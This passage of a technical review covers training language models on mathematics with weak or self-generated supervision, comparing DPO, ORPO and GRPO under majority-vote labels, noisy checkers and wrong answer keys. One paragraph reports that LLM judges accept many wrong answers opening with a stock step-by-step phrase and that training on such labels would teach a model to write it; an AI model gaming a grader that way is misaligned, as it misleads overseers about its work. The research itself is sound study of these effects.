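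The table gives the strong model's greedy accuracy in percent. The ORPO variant combines SFT on the chosen solution with a preference term.

| Test and weak model | After SFT | Then DPO | Then ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 62.62 | 66.19 | 68.16 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 56.03 | 64.52 | 63.91 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 68.39 | 70.96 | 72.18 |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 14.00 | 12.00 | 15.00 |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 14.20 | 11.60 | 16.00 |
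| MATH, Mistral-7b | 14.80 | 13.40 | 17.00 |

On GSM8K, the strong model scored far higher than its supervisors, which scored 33.8%, 25.2% and 59.5%. With Mistral-7b as the weak model, ORPO about matched the roughly 72% accuracy of SFT on human-written solutions. Plain SFT on everything the weak model wrote did much worse, reaching 29.0% with Gemma-2b.

The 8.5-point gain from DPO with Gemma-2b somewhat overstates the benefit, because DPO started from a lower-scoring version of the strong model. That version scored 56.0%, no better than the original Llama2-70b with four weak solutions in its prompt (56.5%). A version fine-tuned only on the strong model's own matching solutions scored 60.1%, and the DPO model scored 4.4 points higher than that. The researchers started from the lower-scoring version because its samples were more varied. It solved 85.1% of problems at least once in ten attempts,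 compared with 80.1% for the higher-scoring version.

On MATH, DPO lowered accuracy with all three weak models and ORPO raised it. Yang and colleagues attribute the drops to the lack of regularization in the DPO loss, which fits the evidence for adding a likelihood term. The test had only 500 problems, so each change is small enough to be chance, but the same pattern across three weak models is less likely to be. However, they tried three settings of the ORPO loss and list only one for DPO. On the hardest problems, levels 4 and 5, the ORPO models beat the strong model trained on human-written solutions.

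The researchers also used OlympicArena, a collection of very hard questions from several disciplines, to get closer to a case in which people can't supply reliable answers. They chose it because Llama3-70b already did well on GsM8K and MATH with little more than a few examples in its prompt, and further training helped little or even did harm. On OlympicArena, the weaker Llama3-8b-instruct supervised Llama3-70b on 6,020 questions. The weak model scored 11.8%. SFT on all its solutions brought the strong model to 12.5%, and the two-stage method brought it to 15.7%. That difference is about ten of the 313 test questions, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

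### What the weak model's solutions contribute

Yang and colleagues also ran a control in which the strong model wrote both solutions in every pair. With Llama2-7b as the weak model, DPO on these pairs lowered GSM8K accuracy from 62.62% to 62.40%, a difference of three problems. DPO on pairs that included a solution from the weak model had raised it to 66.19%.

They argue that without an answer key, the chosen and rejected solutions are those with more and less frequent answers, and that the model learns little from ranking them because it already favors the frequent ones. This explanation is incomplete, because greedy decoding often misses the majority answer, as it did with Llama-2-70B-Chat, so the model can still learn a good deal from the vote.

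The weak solutions may also have helped by undoing some of the effect of SFT, which had trained the strong model to imitate the weak model's writing as well as its own. This could have happened when the weak model was usually wrong, because its solutions were then the rejected ones in most pairs. DPO's gain was smaller with better weak models: 8.5 points with Gemma-2b, 3.6 with Llama2-7b and 2.6 with Mistral-7b. Three results can't establish a trend, and nobody has tested this explanation.

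Other weak-to-strong methods also train a model on responses written by another model. In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) train models to be helpful and harmless using pairs in which another model wrote the chosen response and the model itself wrote the rejected one. They argue that a model can collapse if training keeps reinforcing its own familiar responses. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) train strong models on a weak model's successful and failed attempts at interactive tasks, and report substantial improvements.

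How much accurate sorting matters depends on the weak model. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, using SFT on long reasoning chains. Their weak models had already been trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The table gives the strong model's accuracy, in percent, on 500 MATH problems. The last column gives its accuracy after GRPO with an answer key and no weak model.

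| Strong model | Weak model | Before training | SFT on all weak solutions | SFT on correct weak solutions | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.5B | 60.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 62.2 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 80.6 |

Removing the incorrect solutions added 17 points with the weakest supervisor and less than one point with the strongest. The filter used the answer key, so these are the gains from perfect sorting. Agreement labels could achieve only part of these gains.

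### Weighting pairs by their votes

Prasad and colleagues use only one model and let the size of the majority decide how much each pair counts. They draw $k$ samples per problem and let $V(y)$ be the number of samples with the same final answer as $y$. The chosen solution has the most common answer and the rejected solution has the least common one. The loss is DPO with the likelihood term, multiplied by a weight:

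$$w(x) = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = w(x)\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \, \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

In the bakery problem, five of the eight samples ended in 25, two in 15 and one in 30. The weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A seven-to-one split would give 0.75, and a tie would give zero.

The rejected solution here is the one that ended in 30, although 15 was the more common mistake. An answer that appears only once is more likely to be wrong. However, this choice makes training put less weight on the model's most frequent errors, which random pairing would emphasize.

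They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B for two rounds, with eight samples per problem and α = 1. If the samples agreed too much to supply a rejected solution, they drew eight more at a higher temperature. Because the method doesn't need an answer key, they could get more training data by having the instruction-tuned version of the model write new problems. They dropped those on which fewer than half the samples agreed.

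The table gives accuracy in percent after two rounds, unless it says otherwise. "Vote" is the majority vote over eight samples.

| Training | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | MATH, greedy | MATH, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.17 | 51.80 | 14.46 | 18.20 |
| SFT on majority solutions | 56.71 | 62.55 | 16.96 | 20.20 |
| Pairs ranked by a reward model | 50.11 | 61.25 | 18.08 | 22.64 |
| Pairs labelled by agreement, round 1 | 61.03 | 71.49 | 17.36 | 25.70 |
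| Pairs labelled by agreement, round 2 | 63.91 | 71.11 | 19.72 | 24.58 |
| Pairs from the answer key | 64.29 | 72.56 | 20.32 | 26.88 |
| Answer key, plus agreement on new problems | 66.64 | 74.75 | 20.48 | 26.92 |

Training on agreement labels scored within a percentage point of training on the answer key on both tests. The final comparison slightly favors agreement, because only the agreement run used new problems. When the answer-key run also used them, its lead on GSM8K grew to 2.7 points. The first GSM8K round is a fairer comparison because neither run used new problems. In that round, agreement reached 61.03%, compared with 61.41% for the answer key.

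After training, the model's greedy accuracy on GSM8K was 12 points higher than the original model's majority vote, so it had learned more than to reproduce its own vote on each problem. Some of the improvement may come from practice at following the prompt and answer format, because the base model had no instruction tuning. SFT on the majority solutions alone produced 15.5 of the 22.7 points gained.

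The labels still depended partly on human answers. Prasad and colleagues held back about 800 answered problems from each training set and used them to choose thresholds and checkpoints. Someone without answers would have to guess when to stop training.

The results were similar on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy rose from 43.14% to 64.22% on GSM8K and from 15.70% to 23.20% on MATH. With pairs labelled using the answer key, it reached 65.50% on GSM8K and 22.86% on MATH.

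A third test used ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles with no training set. The model trained on the test puzzles themselves, without solutions, and on reworded versions of them. Its accuracy rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, slightly above the 17.2% that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored without this training. SFT on majority solutions reached 16.8%, so the preference pairs added little here.

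In *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024) report that their method raised the score of Mathstral-7B, a model already good at mathematics, from 58.3% to 68.6% on MATH and from 85.6% to 90.3% on GSM8K. But they drew labels from larger models as well as from agreement, so these scores don't isolate the effect of voting. *Semantic Voting* (2025) extends the idea to open-ended tasks, where no two answers match exactly, by scoring each candidate and pairing the highest-scoring one with the lowest.

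### Cleaner labels and fewer problems

A stricter threshold gives more accurate labels but discards more problems. Prasad and colleagues measured this trade-off on MATH after one round. The second column shows how much more often the chosen solution was correct than the rejected one.

| Minimum vote share | Difference in correctness | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 14.46% |
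| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.44% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.34% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.36% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.76% |

Up to a threshold of 50%, the benefit of better labels outweighed the loss of data. At 70%, the labels were most accurate, but training barely helped. With 5,000 test problems, the 2.6-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance in which problems were selected.

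Strict thresholds also change which problems remain. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, trained strong models by SFT on the same problems as Yang and colleagues, keeping only those on which the weak model's ten samples agreed often enough. As they raised the threshold on MATH, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the five-level scale, and the share about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Accuracy rose at first and then fell.

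Recovering some of the discarded problems can improve accuracy further. Shi and colleagues had the fine-tuned strong model answer them and added back those on which its own samples agreed. With Llama 3 8B Instruct supervising Llama 3 70B, GSM8K accuracy was 75.2% without filtering, 80.3% with filtering and 81.5% after adding the recovered problems. With two DeepSeek models, the corresponding scores were 62.4%, 71.1% and 72.9%.

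A fixed threshold can't suit every model and test. The 50% threshold that worked for Prasad and colleagues kept at most about a quarter of the original MATH problems, and they found it by checking accuracy on problems with known answers.

### Agreement rises with every round

In all of Prasad and colleagues' experiments, the share of samples with the most common answer grew from round to round. They suggest this happens because the model becomes more accurate, preference training makes its outputs less varied, and the loss directly rewards giving the majority answer more often. Only the gain in accuracy improves the labels.

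A given vote share may therefore be weaker evidence that an answer is correct in later rounds. For example, if training has raised the probability of a wrong answer from 45% to 75%, that answer can pass a threshold that would have excluded it before. Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold for the second round from 50% to 70% on GSM8K and to 60% on MATH.

The advantage of voting over a single attempt also shrinks as training continues. On GSM8K, the majority vote was 10.5 points more accurate than greedy decoding after the first round and 7.2 points after the second, because greedy accuracy was still rising while the vote's accuracy had stopped improving. A third round added only 0.3 points of greedy accuracy on GSM8K and almost nothing on MATH. When the third round used problems from the test set, without their answers, greedy accuracy on GSM8K rose by 1.4 points, so new questions may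 help more than reusing old ones.

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports a similar limit outside mathematics. A second round of training made the model's answers more consistent with one another but didn't improve its test performance. Rising agreement is therefore poor evidence that training is working. On the 2025 AIME, it accompanied a complete collapse.

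### Why self-generated pairs failed in one study and worked in another

Yang and colleagues gained nothing from pairs that the strong model wrote entirely by itself, while Prasad and colleagues gained almost 20 points on GSM8K in their first round. The two experiments differ in at least six ways:

| Difference | Yang and colleagues' control | Prasad and colleagues | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
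| Starting model | Llama2-70b | Llama 3 8B | untested |
| Earlier SFT | on matching solutions | none | untested directly |
| Likelihood term | none | α = 1 | untested on these pairs |
| Vote weights | none | yes | tested, a small effect |
| New problems | none | from round 2 on GSM8K | not needed for the first gain |
| Passes over the pairs | one | up to ten, keeping the best | untested |

The vote weights can't explain the disagreement. When Prasad and colleagues gave every pair a weight of one, GSM8K accuracy still reached 58.53% after one round and 62.62% after two. The weights added 2.5 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second on GSM8K, and 1.4 and 1.0 on MATH. New problems can't explain the disagreement either, because the first GSM8K round used none.

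Earlier SFT probably accounts for much of the difference. Yang and colleagues' strong model had already been trained on solutions with agreed answers before DPO. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, that kind of SFT produced about two thirds of the total gain on GSM8K. Their model started at 41%, with a lot of easy improvement still available, while the control started at 63%, with some of that improvement already made.

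The likelihood term is the most likely cause of the remaining third, about seven points. The control resembles Pang and colleagues' run of SFT followed by DPO without the likelihood term. That run lowered GSM8K accuracy even with an answer key, whereas DPO with the likelihood term raised it. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) also reports that plain DPO on whole solutions lowered GSM8K accuracy on three models, by 7.0, 16.2 and 61.0 points, and raised it by 0.9 points on a fourth.

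However, training can still improve a model without a likelihood term. Plain DPO improved Yang and colleagues' model on GSM8K when each pair included a weak solution. Wang and colleagues also improved instruction-tuned models with self-generated pairs, using a likelihood loss only to protect some earlier unanimous answers. With labels from a simple vote, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 63.5% to 71.4% on 500 MATH problems. Their method sampled new solutions and updated the reference model at every step, which may have prevented the damage DPO can do on a fixed set of pairs. It also trained on the test questions over many passes.

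The control is a single run with one weak model, so it is weak evidence that self-generated pairs are useless. Four runs training Llama2-70b on self-generated pairs, with and without the earlier SFT and with and without the likelihood term, would do much to settle the question. If the fine-tuned model improved only with the term, the loss would be the problem. If neither fine-tuned run improved but both of the others did, SFT would already have taught the model most of what it could learn from its own votes.

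## How wrong labels affect training

Besides mistaken votes, wrong labels come from errors in answer keys and from checkers that reject some correct answers and accept some incorrect ones. How much an error harms training depends on how it affects the preference pair and whether it recurs.

### Reversed pairs and tied pairs

A pair is reversed if the chosen solution is incorrect and the rejected one is correct. Training on a reversed pair teaches the model to favor the incorrect solution. A pair is tied if both solutions are correct or both are incorrect. Tied pairs carry no information about correctness, but DPO still widens the margin between the two solutions, so the model learns whatever else separates them, such as length or wording.

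Most experiments on noisy preferences simulate reversals by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in randomly selected pairs. A checker that makes occasional errors mostly produces ties instead.

Labeling errors can also be random or systematic. Random errors occur independently from one solution to the next, so their effects tend to cancel over many pairs. Systematic errors recur under the same conditions, so sampling more solutions doesn't fix them. For example, a checker that can't parse fractions rejects every correct answer written as one, and a wrong entry in the answer key mislabels every correct solution to that problem.

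### A checker that makes random errors

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, and a checker makes random errors, accepting 5% of incorrect solutions and rejecting 10% of correct ones. Of 1,000 solutions, 300 are correct and 700 are incorrect. The checker accepts 270 correct solutions and 35 incorrect ones, and rejects 30 correct solutions and 665 incorrect ones.

A random pair takes its chosen solution from the 305 accepted and its rejected solution from the 695 others. The chance that both labels are right is 270/305 × 665/695, or about 85%. A pair is reversed only if both labels are wrong, which has a chance of 35/305 × 30/695, or 0.5%. The remaining 15% of pairs are ties.

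| Solve rate | Accepted solutions that are correct | Properly ordered pairs | Tied, both correct | Tied, both incorrect | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 27% | 0.1% | 73% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 89% | 85% | 4% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 51% | 48% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The same checker's "correct" labels are far less reliable on very hard problems. When the solve rate is 2%, it accepts 18 correct and 49 incorrect solutions out of every 1,000 sampled, so only about 27% of the solutions labelled "correct" are correct. A second check on the accepted solutions would raise that to about 87%, provided its errors were independent of the first check's. On easy problems, false rejections are the main problem, and nearly half the pairs contain two correct solutions, one of them wrongly labelled "incorrect".

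These random errors slow the model down without misdirecting it, at least at first. Let $a$ be the share of incorrect solutions that the checker accepts, $b$ the share of correct ones that it rejects, and $p$ the solve rate. The checker accepts a solution with probability $q = a + (1-a-b)p$. By the averaging argument used earlier for perfect labels, the average first DPO update is

$$\frac{\nabla q}{q(1-q)} = \frac{(1 - a - b)\,\nabla p}{q(1-q)}$$

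The training signal still points toward a higher solve rate as long as $a + b$ is less than 1. With the 5% and 10% error rates, its strength is 27% of what it would be with perfect labels at a solve rate of 2%, 84% at 30% and 51% at 90%.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a matching result for RLVR in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They show that the average reward from a noisy checker is a linear function of the true reward, with slope $1-a-b$.

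Real checkers make systematic errors too. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of one math dataset in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked incorrect were correct. If every accepted solution were right, the same share of random pairs from such labels would contain two correct solutions. They also cite evidence that language models used as judges accept 35% to 67% of wrong answers that open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Pairs labelled this way would teach a model to write the phrase.

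One experiment simulated systematic errors by making a checker's false-rejection rate depend on the answer's format. The rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, while the false-acceptance rate was 20% for all of them. GRPO with these rewards lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on six math tests from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with either of two corrections based on estimated error rates raised it instead, to 31.2% with one and 31.9% with the other. Both corrections also bypass GRPO's usual rescaling of rewards within a group, so the gain may not come entirely from the better error estimates.

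### Wrong answer keys and mistaken majorities

A wrong answer key reverses many preference pairs at once. In the bakery problem, five of the eight solutions ended in 25, the correct answer, two in 15 and one in 30. If the key wrongly listed 15, the two solutions ending in 15 would be labeled correct and the other six incorrect. Of the 12 possible pairs, ten would rank an incorrect solution above a correct one, and the other two would pair two incorrect solutions.

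If the key listed 40 instead, no solution would match it, so no pairs would form and the problem would drop out of training, wasting its samples. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key "inactive" if the model can't produce its answer, as here, and "active" if it can. Training on an active key rewards the model for a mistake.

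A wrong label chosen by majority vote always marks some wrong solutions as correct, because the label is the model's most common answer. If 60% of the bakery solutions ended in the wrong answer, 15, 30% in the correct answer, 25, and 10% in other answers, three quarters of the random pairs would prefer a wrong solution to a correct one.

On a problem with an active wrong key, the average first update raises the probability of the wrong answer, so more samples only make the push steadier. Any help has to come from other problems. Yang and colleagues analyze this for GRPO. Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong keys, and let $\gamma$ measure how far learning on one problem carries over to another. Clean problems push with strength $G_c$ and mislabelled ones with strength $G_n$. On a mislabelled problem, the average drift toward the correct answer is then roughly

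$$(1 - \rho)\,\gamma\, G_c - \rho\, G_n$$

If the training updates are equally strong and half the learning transfers to other problems, the model can tolerate wrong answer keys on up to a third of its problems. The proof assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong one, so it doesn't cover problems where the model's most common answer is wrong.

### What random flips do to DPO

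The theory of noisy labels in DPO mostly concerns random flips. Let $P$ be the true probability that a judge prefers the first response of a pair, and suppose a share $\eta$ of the labels, less than half, has been swapped at random. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that the model that minimizes the DPO loss then assigns this preference a probability of

$$P_\eta = P + (1 - 2P)\,\eta$$

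When a perfect answer key labels the pairs, $P$ is 1, and flipping a fraction $\eta$ of the labels lowers the optimum to $1 - \eta$. The best margin then falls from infinity to $\log((1-\eta)/\eta)$, which is 2.2 with 10% of labels flipped, 1.4 with 20% and 0.4 with 40%. If two solutions are equally good, $P$ is 0.5 and flips don't change the optimum.

The weight that DPO gives each pair explains this ceiling. Suppose training has produced a margin of 3 in favor of correct solutions. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.05β, but a swapped pair, whose margin is −3, has a weight of 0.95β. Each swapped pair reduces the margin about 20 times as strongly as a correctly labelled pair increases it, so one swapped pair in 21 is enough to stop further progress.

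This calculation assumes the model can't distinguish swapped labels from correct ones. But a model that trains for many passes over a small set can memorize the swapped pairs. When Liang and colleagues swapped 20% of the labels in a set of Reddit summaries, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass of DPO to 48.6% after three. Some of that drop may be ordinary overtraining, since DPO's results can also get worse when no labels are swapped.

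### Losses that allow for flips

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes in a little of the opposite label. Writing $L(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$, and ε for the assumed flip rate, the conservative loss is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\, L(m) + \varepsilon\, L(-m)$$

With ε = 0.1, training on clean pairs labelled by the answer key stops at a margin of 2.2. This limit prevents overconfidence but doesn't correct swapped labels. If 10% of the labels are swapped, the effects of ε and the swaps combine, and the best margin drops to 1.5.

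Robust DPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), subtracts the opposite label instead. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, build on its loss, which is

$$\frac{(1 - \varepsilon)\, L(m) - \varepsilon\, L(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

If ε equals the true flip rate, the average of this loss over random flips is exactly the loss on clean labels, so the method needs to know the flip rate. The best margin for pairs labelled from the answer key is again infinite. Because the loss on a single pair has no lower limit, training keeps widening the margin even on pairs the model has fully learned. That seems risky for DPO on similar solutions, where a growing margin can make both solutions less likely.

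Neither loss tries to find out which labels are wrong. Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, reduces the influence of pairs that the model contradicts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\right]$$

The average is over pairs, and β′ is a new setting, separate from β. At a true margin of 3, a swapped pair affects the update 20 times as much as a correctly labeled pair under DPO. This ratio falls to 4.5 with β′ = 2, 1 with β′ = 1 and 1/20 with β′ = 0.5.

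ROPO also limits the influence of pairs whose labels the model disagrees with. It adds a term, $\sigma(-m)$, that can't exceed 1 however much they disagree, and randomly flipping fewer than half the labels doesn't move its minimum. With the setting Liang and colleagues used in their main experiments, a swapped pair at a true margin of 3 has a gradient about 2.3 times as large as a correctly labeled one. ROPO then discards the pairs with the largest losses, typically 20% of them. With 40% of the summary labels swapped, Mistral-7B won 75.8% of comparisons after ROPO and 49.6% after DPO. But ROPO also beat DPO by 16 points with no added flips, so its advantage doesn't come only from resisting them.

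Both of these methods treat disagreement between the model and the label as a sign that the label is wrong. In mathematics, it may equally mean that the problem is hard. If a tempting mistake has become more likely than the correct solution, the pair looks exactly like a mislabelled one, but it is also the kind of pair the model can learn the most from.

ROPO's last step transfers especially badly to mathematics. To replace discarded pairs, it samples new responses from the model and always marks them as rejected, even though some of those solutions would be correct.

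### Correcting one pair at a time

Two methods from 2026 can reverse a suspicious label instead of only reducing its influence. One of them, *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), treats each pair as a mixture of clean, flipped and tied states. A margin well above the recent average favors the clean state, one well below it favors the flipped state, and one near it favors a tie. The loss mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the labels swapped, and a penalty on large margins in either direction. Training begins with plain DPO because the margins are not yet informative.

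Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and replace $\sigma(m)$ in the loss with

$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1 - w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

A pair with weight $w = 1$ is treated as in ordinary DPO, a pair with $w = 0.5$ has no effect, and a pair with $w = 0$ has its label reversed. After an initial DPO run, the method alternates between updating these pair weights and updating the model. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label.

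They compared several methods on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The table gives each method's win rate, in percent, against DPO trained on the original labels. Conservative and robust DPO were given the true label-flip rate.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
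| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The results in the last two rows are impressive but odd, because these methods didn't find the flipped labels very well. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of them, and at least half of the pairs it flagged were not flipped. PLC-DPO spread its corrections so evenly that flipped pairs received no more than their proportional share. Cho and colleagues found a better signal in their own tests, where the flipped state received more weight as they corrupted more labels. The methods may be correcting natural errors in UltraFeedback, but part of the benefit probably comes from restraining large margins in general.

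These comparisons all used chat responses, summaries or film-review sentiment rather than mathematical pairs. Most of the methods also assume that a label is either right or reversed. PLC-DPO is the exception, and its lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points when Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of their pairs with equally rated ones. RW-DPO can represent a tie with $w = 0.5$, but Luo and colleagues prove their guarantees only for right and reversed labels, in a simplified linear model.

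Most of these corrections therefore target the smaller problem for a checker like the one above, with 15% ties and 0.5% reversals. Reversals matter when answer keys are wrong or majorities are mistaken, but those errors aren't random. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence may be misleading when the model and the reference share systematic errors. With self-generated solutions, the reference is the model that made the mistakes, so shared errors are likely.

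### Noisy answer keys in RLVR

Researchers have tested noisy labels in mathematics mainly with RLVR. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Most runs used 2,048 problems, each of which the model could solve in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. They replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer to the same problem.

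When up to 30% of the training answers were wrong, results changed little in most cases. Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong answers, but its results on the graph puzzles got worse starting at 50%, as did Llama's on mathematics and science. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost identically whatever the share of wrong answers, so it learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

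Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They started with a dataset from a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, in which every label was supposed to be a wrong answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they checked 20 of the labels, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and some answers were equivalent to the key but written in a form the checker didn't recognize. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, an automatic checker and a GPT-5 judge, they removed 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 wrongly labelled problems.

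They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on different mixtures of clean and wrong labels. Compared with training on clean labels, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points lower when every label was wrong. Training on only wrong labels did no better than rewarding the model just for putting an answer in a box. It also made the model up to 6.1 points worse than before training when it had several attempts at each problem. With 50% wrong labels, five modified versions of GRPO still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean labels.

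The modified versions included one of Cai and colleagues' corrections, which Zhu and Kang supplied with the true noise rates. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the correction allows for a checker that errs on individual solutions, whereas a wrong answer key makes the same error on every attempt at a problem.

Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original versions scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected ones.

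Yang and colleagues tried to repair the labels during training. Their method starts with about five passes of ordinary GRPO. It then replaces a problem's label with the majority answer if the share of samples supporting that answer has been rising and the same answer has won most of the earlier votes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and injected two kinds of wrong label. Inactive labels were strings the model was unlikely to write, and active labels were wrong answers the current model had just produced. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six math tests. The untrained model scored 24.8%.

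| Wrong keys | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with repair | Active, GRPO | Active, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Repairing labels helped in every row. In the run with 50% active noise, over 90% of the majority answers that the method adopted were correct, compared with less than 70% of those it did not adopt. Dropping either of the two conditions made the adopted answers about 20% less accurate.

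One result in the inactive column is hard to explain if inactive keys only waste data, as theory predicts. GRPO reached 40.5% with 2,000 usable problems (4,000 problems with 50% inactive keys), but 44.5% with only 720 usable problems. Unless the larger dataset changed the training in some other way, results may vary by several points between runs by chance, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

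### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a loss in accuracy, and both sides could be describing the same result. Zhu and Kang stress that accuracy drops measurably at noise levels of 20% to 30%, while Rahman and colleagues stress that test scores at these levels mostly stay close to the scores reached with clean labels.

Another part of the difference comes from how the researchers made the labels wrong. Rahman and colleagues chose the wrong answers before training, so each one could do less harm if the model stopped producing it. Yang and colleagues kept adding wrong answers that the model had just written, so the noise continued to match the model's current output. That may be why 10% active noise looks so much worse in their experiment.

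Data cleaning could also matter. A model's most common "incorrect" answer may well be correct, either because it is written in an unusual form or because the answer key is wrong. If some of Rahman and colleagues' replacement answers were correct, their training data contained less noise than the stated rate.

But the biggest difference is probably the model. Rahman and colleagues found that training on just eight problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on 500 MATH problems by about 30 points, and that a run with 2,048 problems scored no higher at the same stage. If a few good examples are enough to bring out what a model learned in pretraining, the model can do well even when most of the labels are wrong. But we can infer little from this kind of robustness about whether noisy labels can teach the model anything new.

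Llama gained much less from eight problems, and many of its correct answers followed reasoning that didn't support them. Rahman and colleagues made it more robust by training the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on worked reasoning chains, before GRPO. The model could then improve when 70% of the labels were wrong, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version could not.

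### Random rewards and majority-vote rewards

The most extreme claims of robustness to wrong labels involve rewards that carry no information. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, but that such rewards often fail to help other model families. On average, a random reward favors no solution over another, so the gain can't come from learning which answers are correct. They suggested that training brings out reasoning habits the models learned in pretraining.

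Random rewards are different from random answer keys. Zhu and Kang gave each problem a random whole number between 1 and 1,000 as its answer, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Most of these keys would be inactive because no sampled solution would match them, but the rare accidental matches could have dominated the training because GRPO divides each reward by the spread within its group. If one solution in 16 matches the key by accident, its rescaled score is 3.9, compared with 1 for each correct solution when half the group is correct.

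In the same year, Lv and colleagues found that RLVR still improved a model when they flipped up to 40% of individual rewards at random. The arithmetic for checkers makes this unsurprising, since with $a = b = 0.4$ the signal keeps a fifth of its strength and still favors correct answers. Zhu and Kang object that real checkers follow fixed rules, so their errors aren't random.

Majority-vote rewards carry information because the majority is often right, but they can also reward agreement regardless of whether the answer is correct. Rahman and colleagues found that these rewards improved only the Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B made temporary progress on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding the model for its own confidence led to collapse in every setting they tried.

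Yang and colleagues had better results with votes, which raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 12 points to 36.9%, slightly above GRPO with half the labels wrong. Ignoring the labels may therefore be no worse than trusting them when half are wrong. Repairing them did better than either, at 41.9% to 44.9%, perhaps because the remaining correct labels kept the votes from drifting.

### What carries over to preference pairs

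Few experiments have injected wrong labels into pairs of a model's own mathematical solutions. In the closest experiments, raising the vote threshold gave cleaner labels and helped until too few pairs remained, and training on deliberately reversed pairs still produced a gain. Neither result isolates the effect of label errors, because a stricter threshold also changes which problems remain, and the reversed pairs came from a different model.

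The distinction between active and inactive keys applies directly, since a key that no solution matches produces no pairs. The finding that random checker errors weaken the average first update without reversing it also applies. Online DPO should behave most like the RLVR experiments, because it keeps sampling new solutions and its average update resembles GRPO's.

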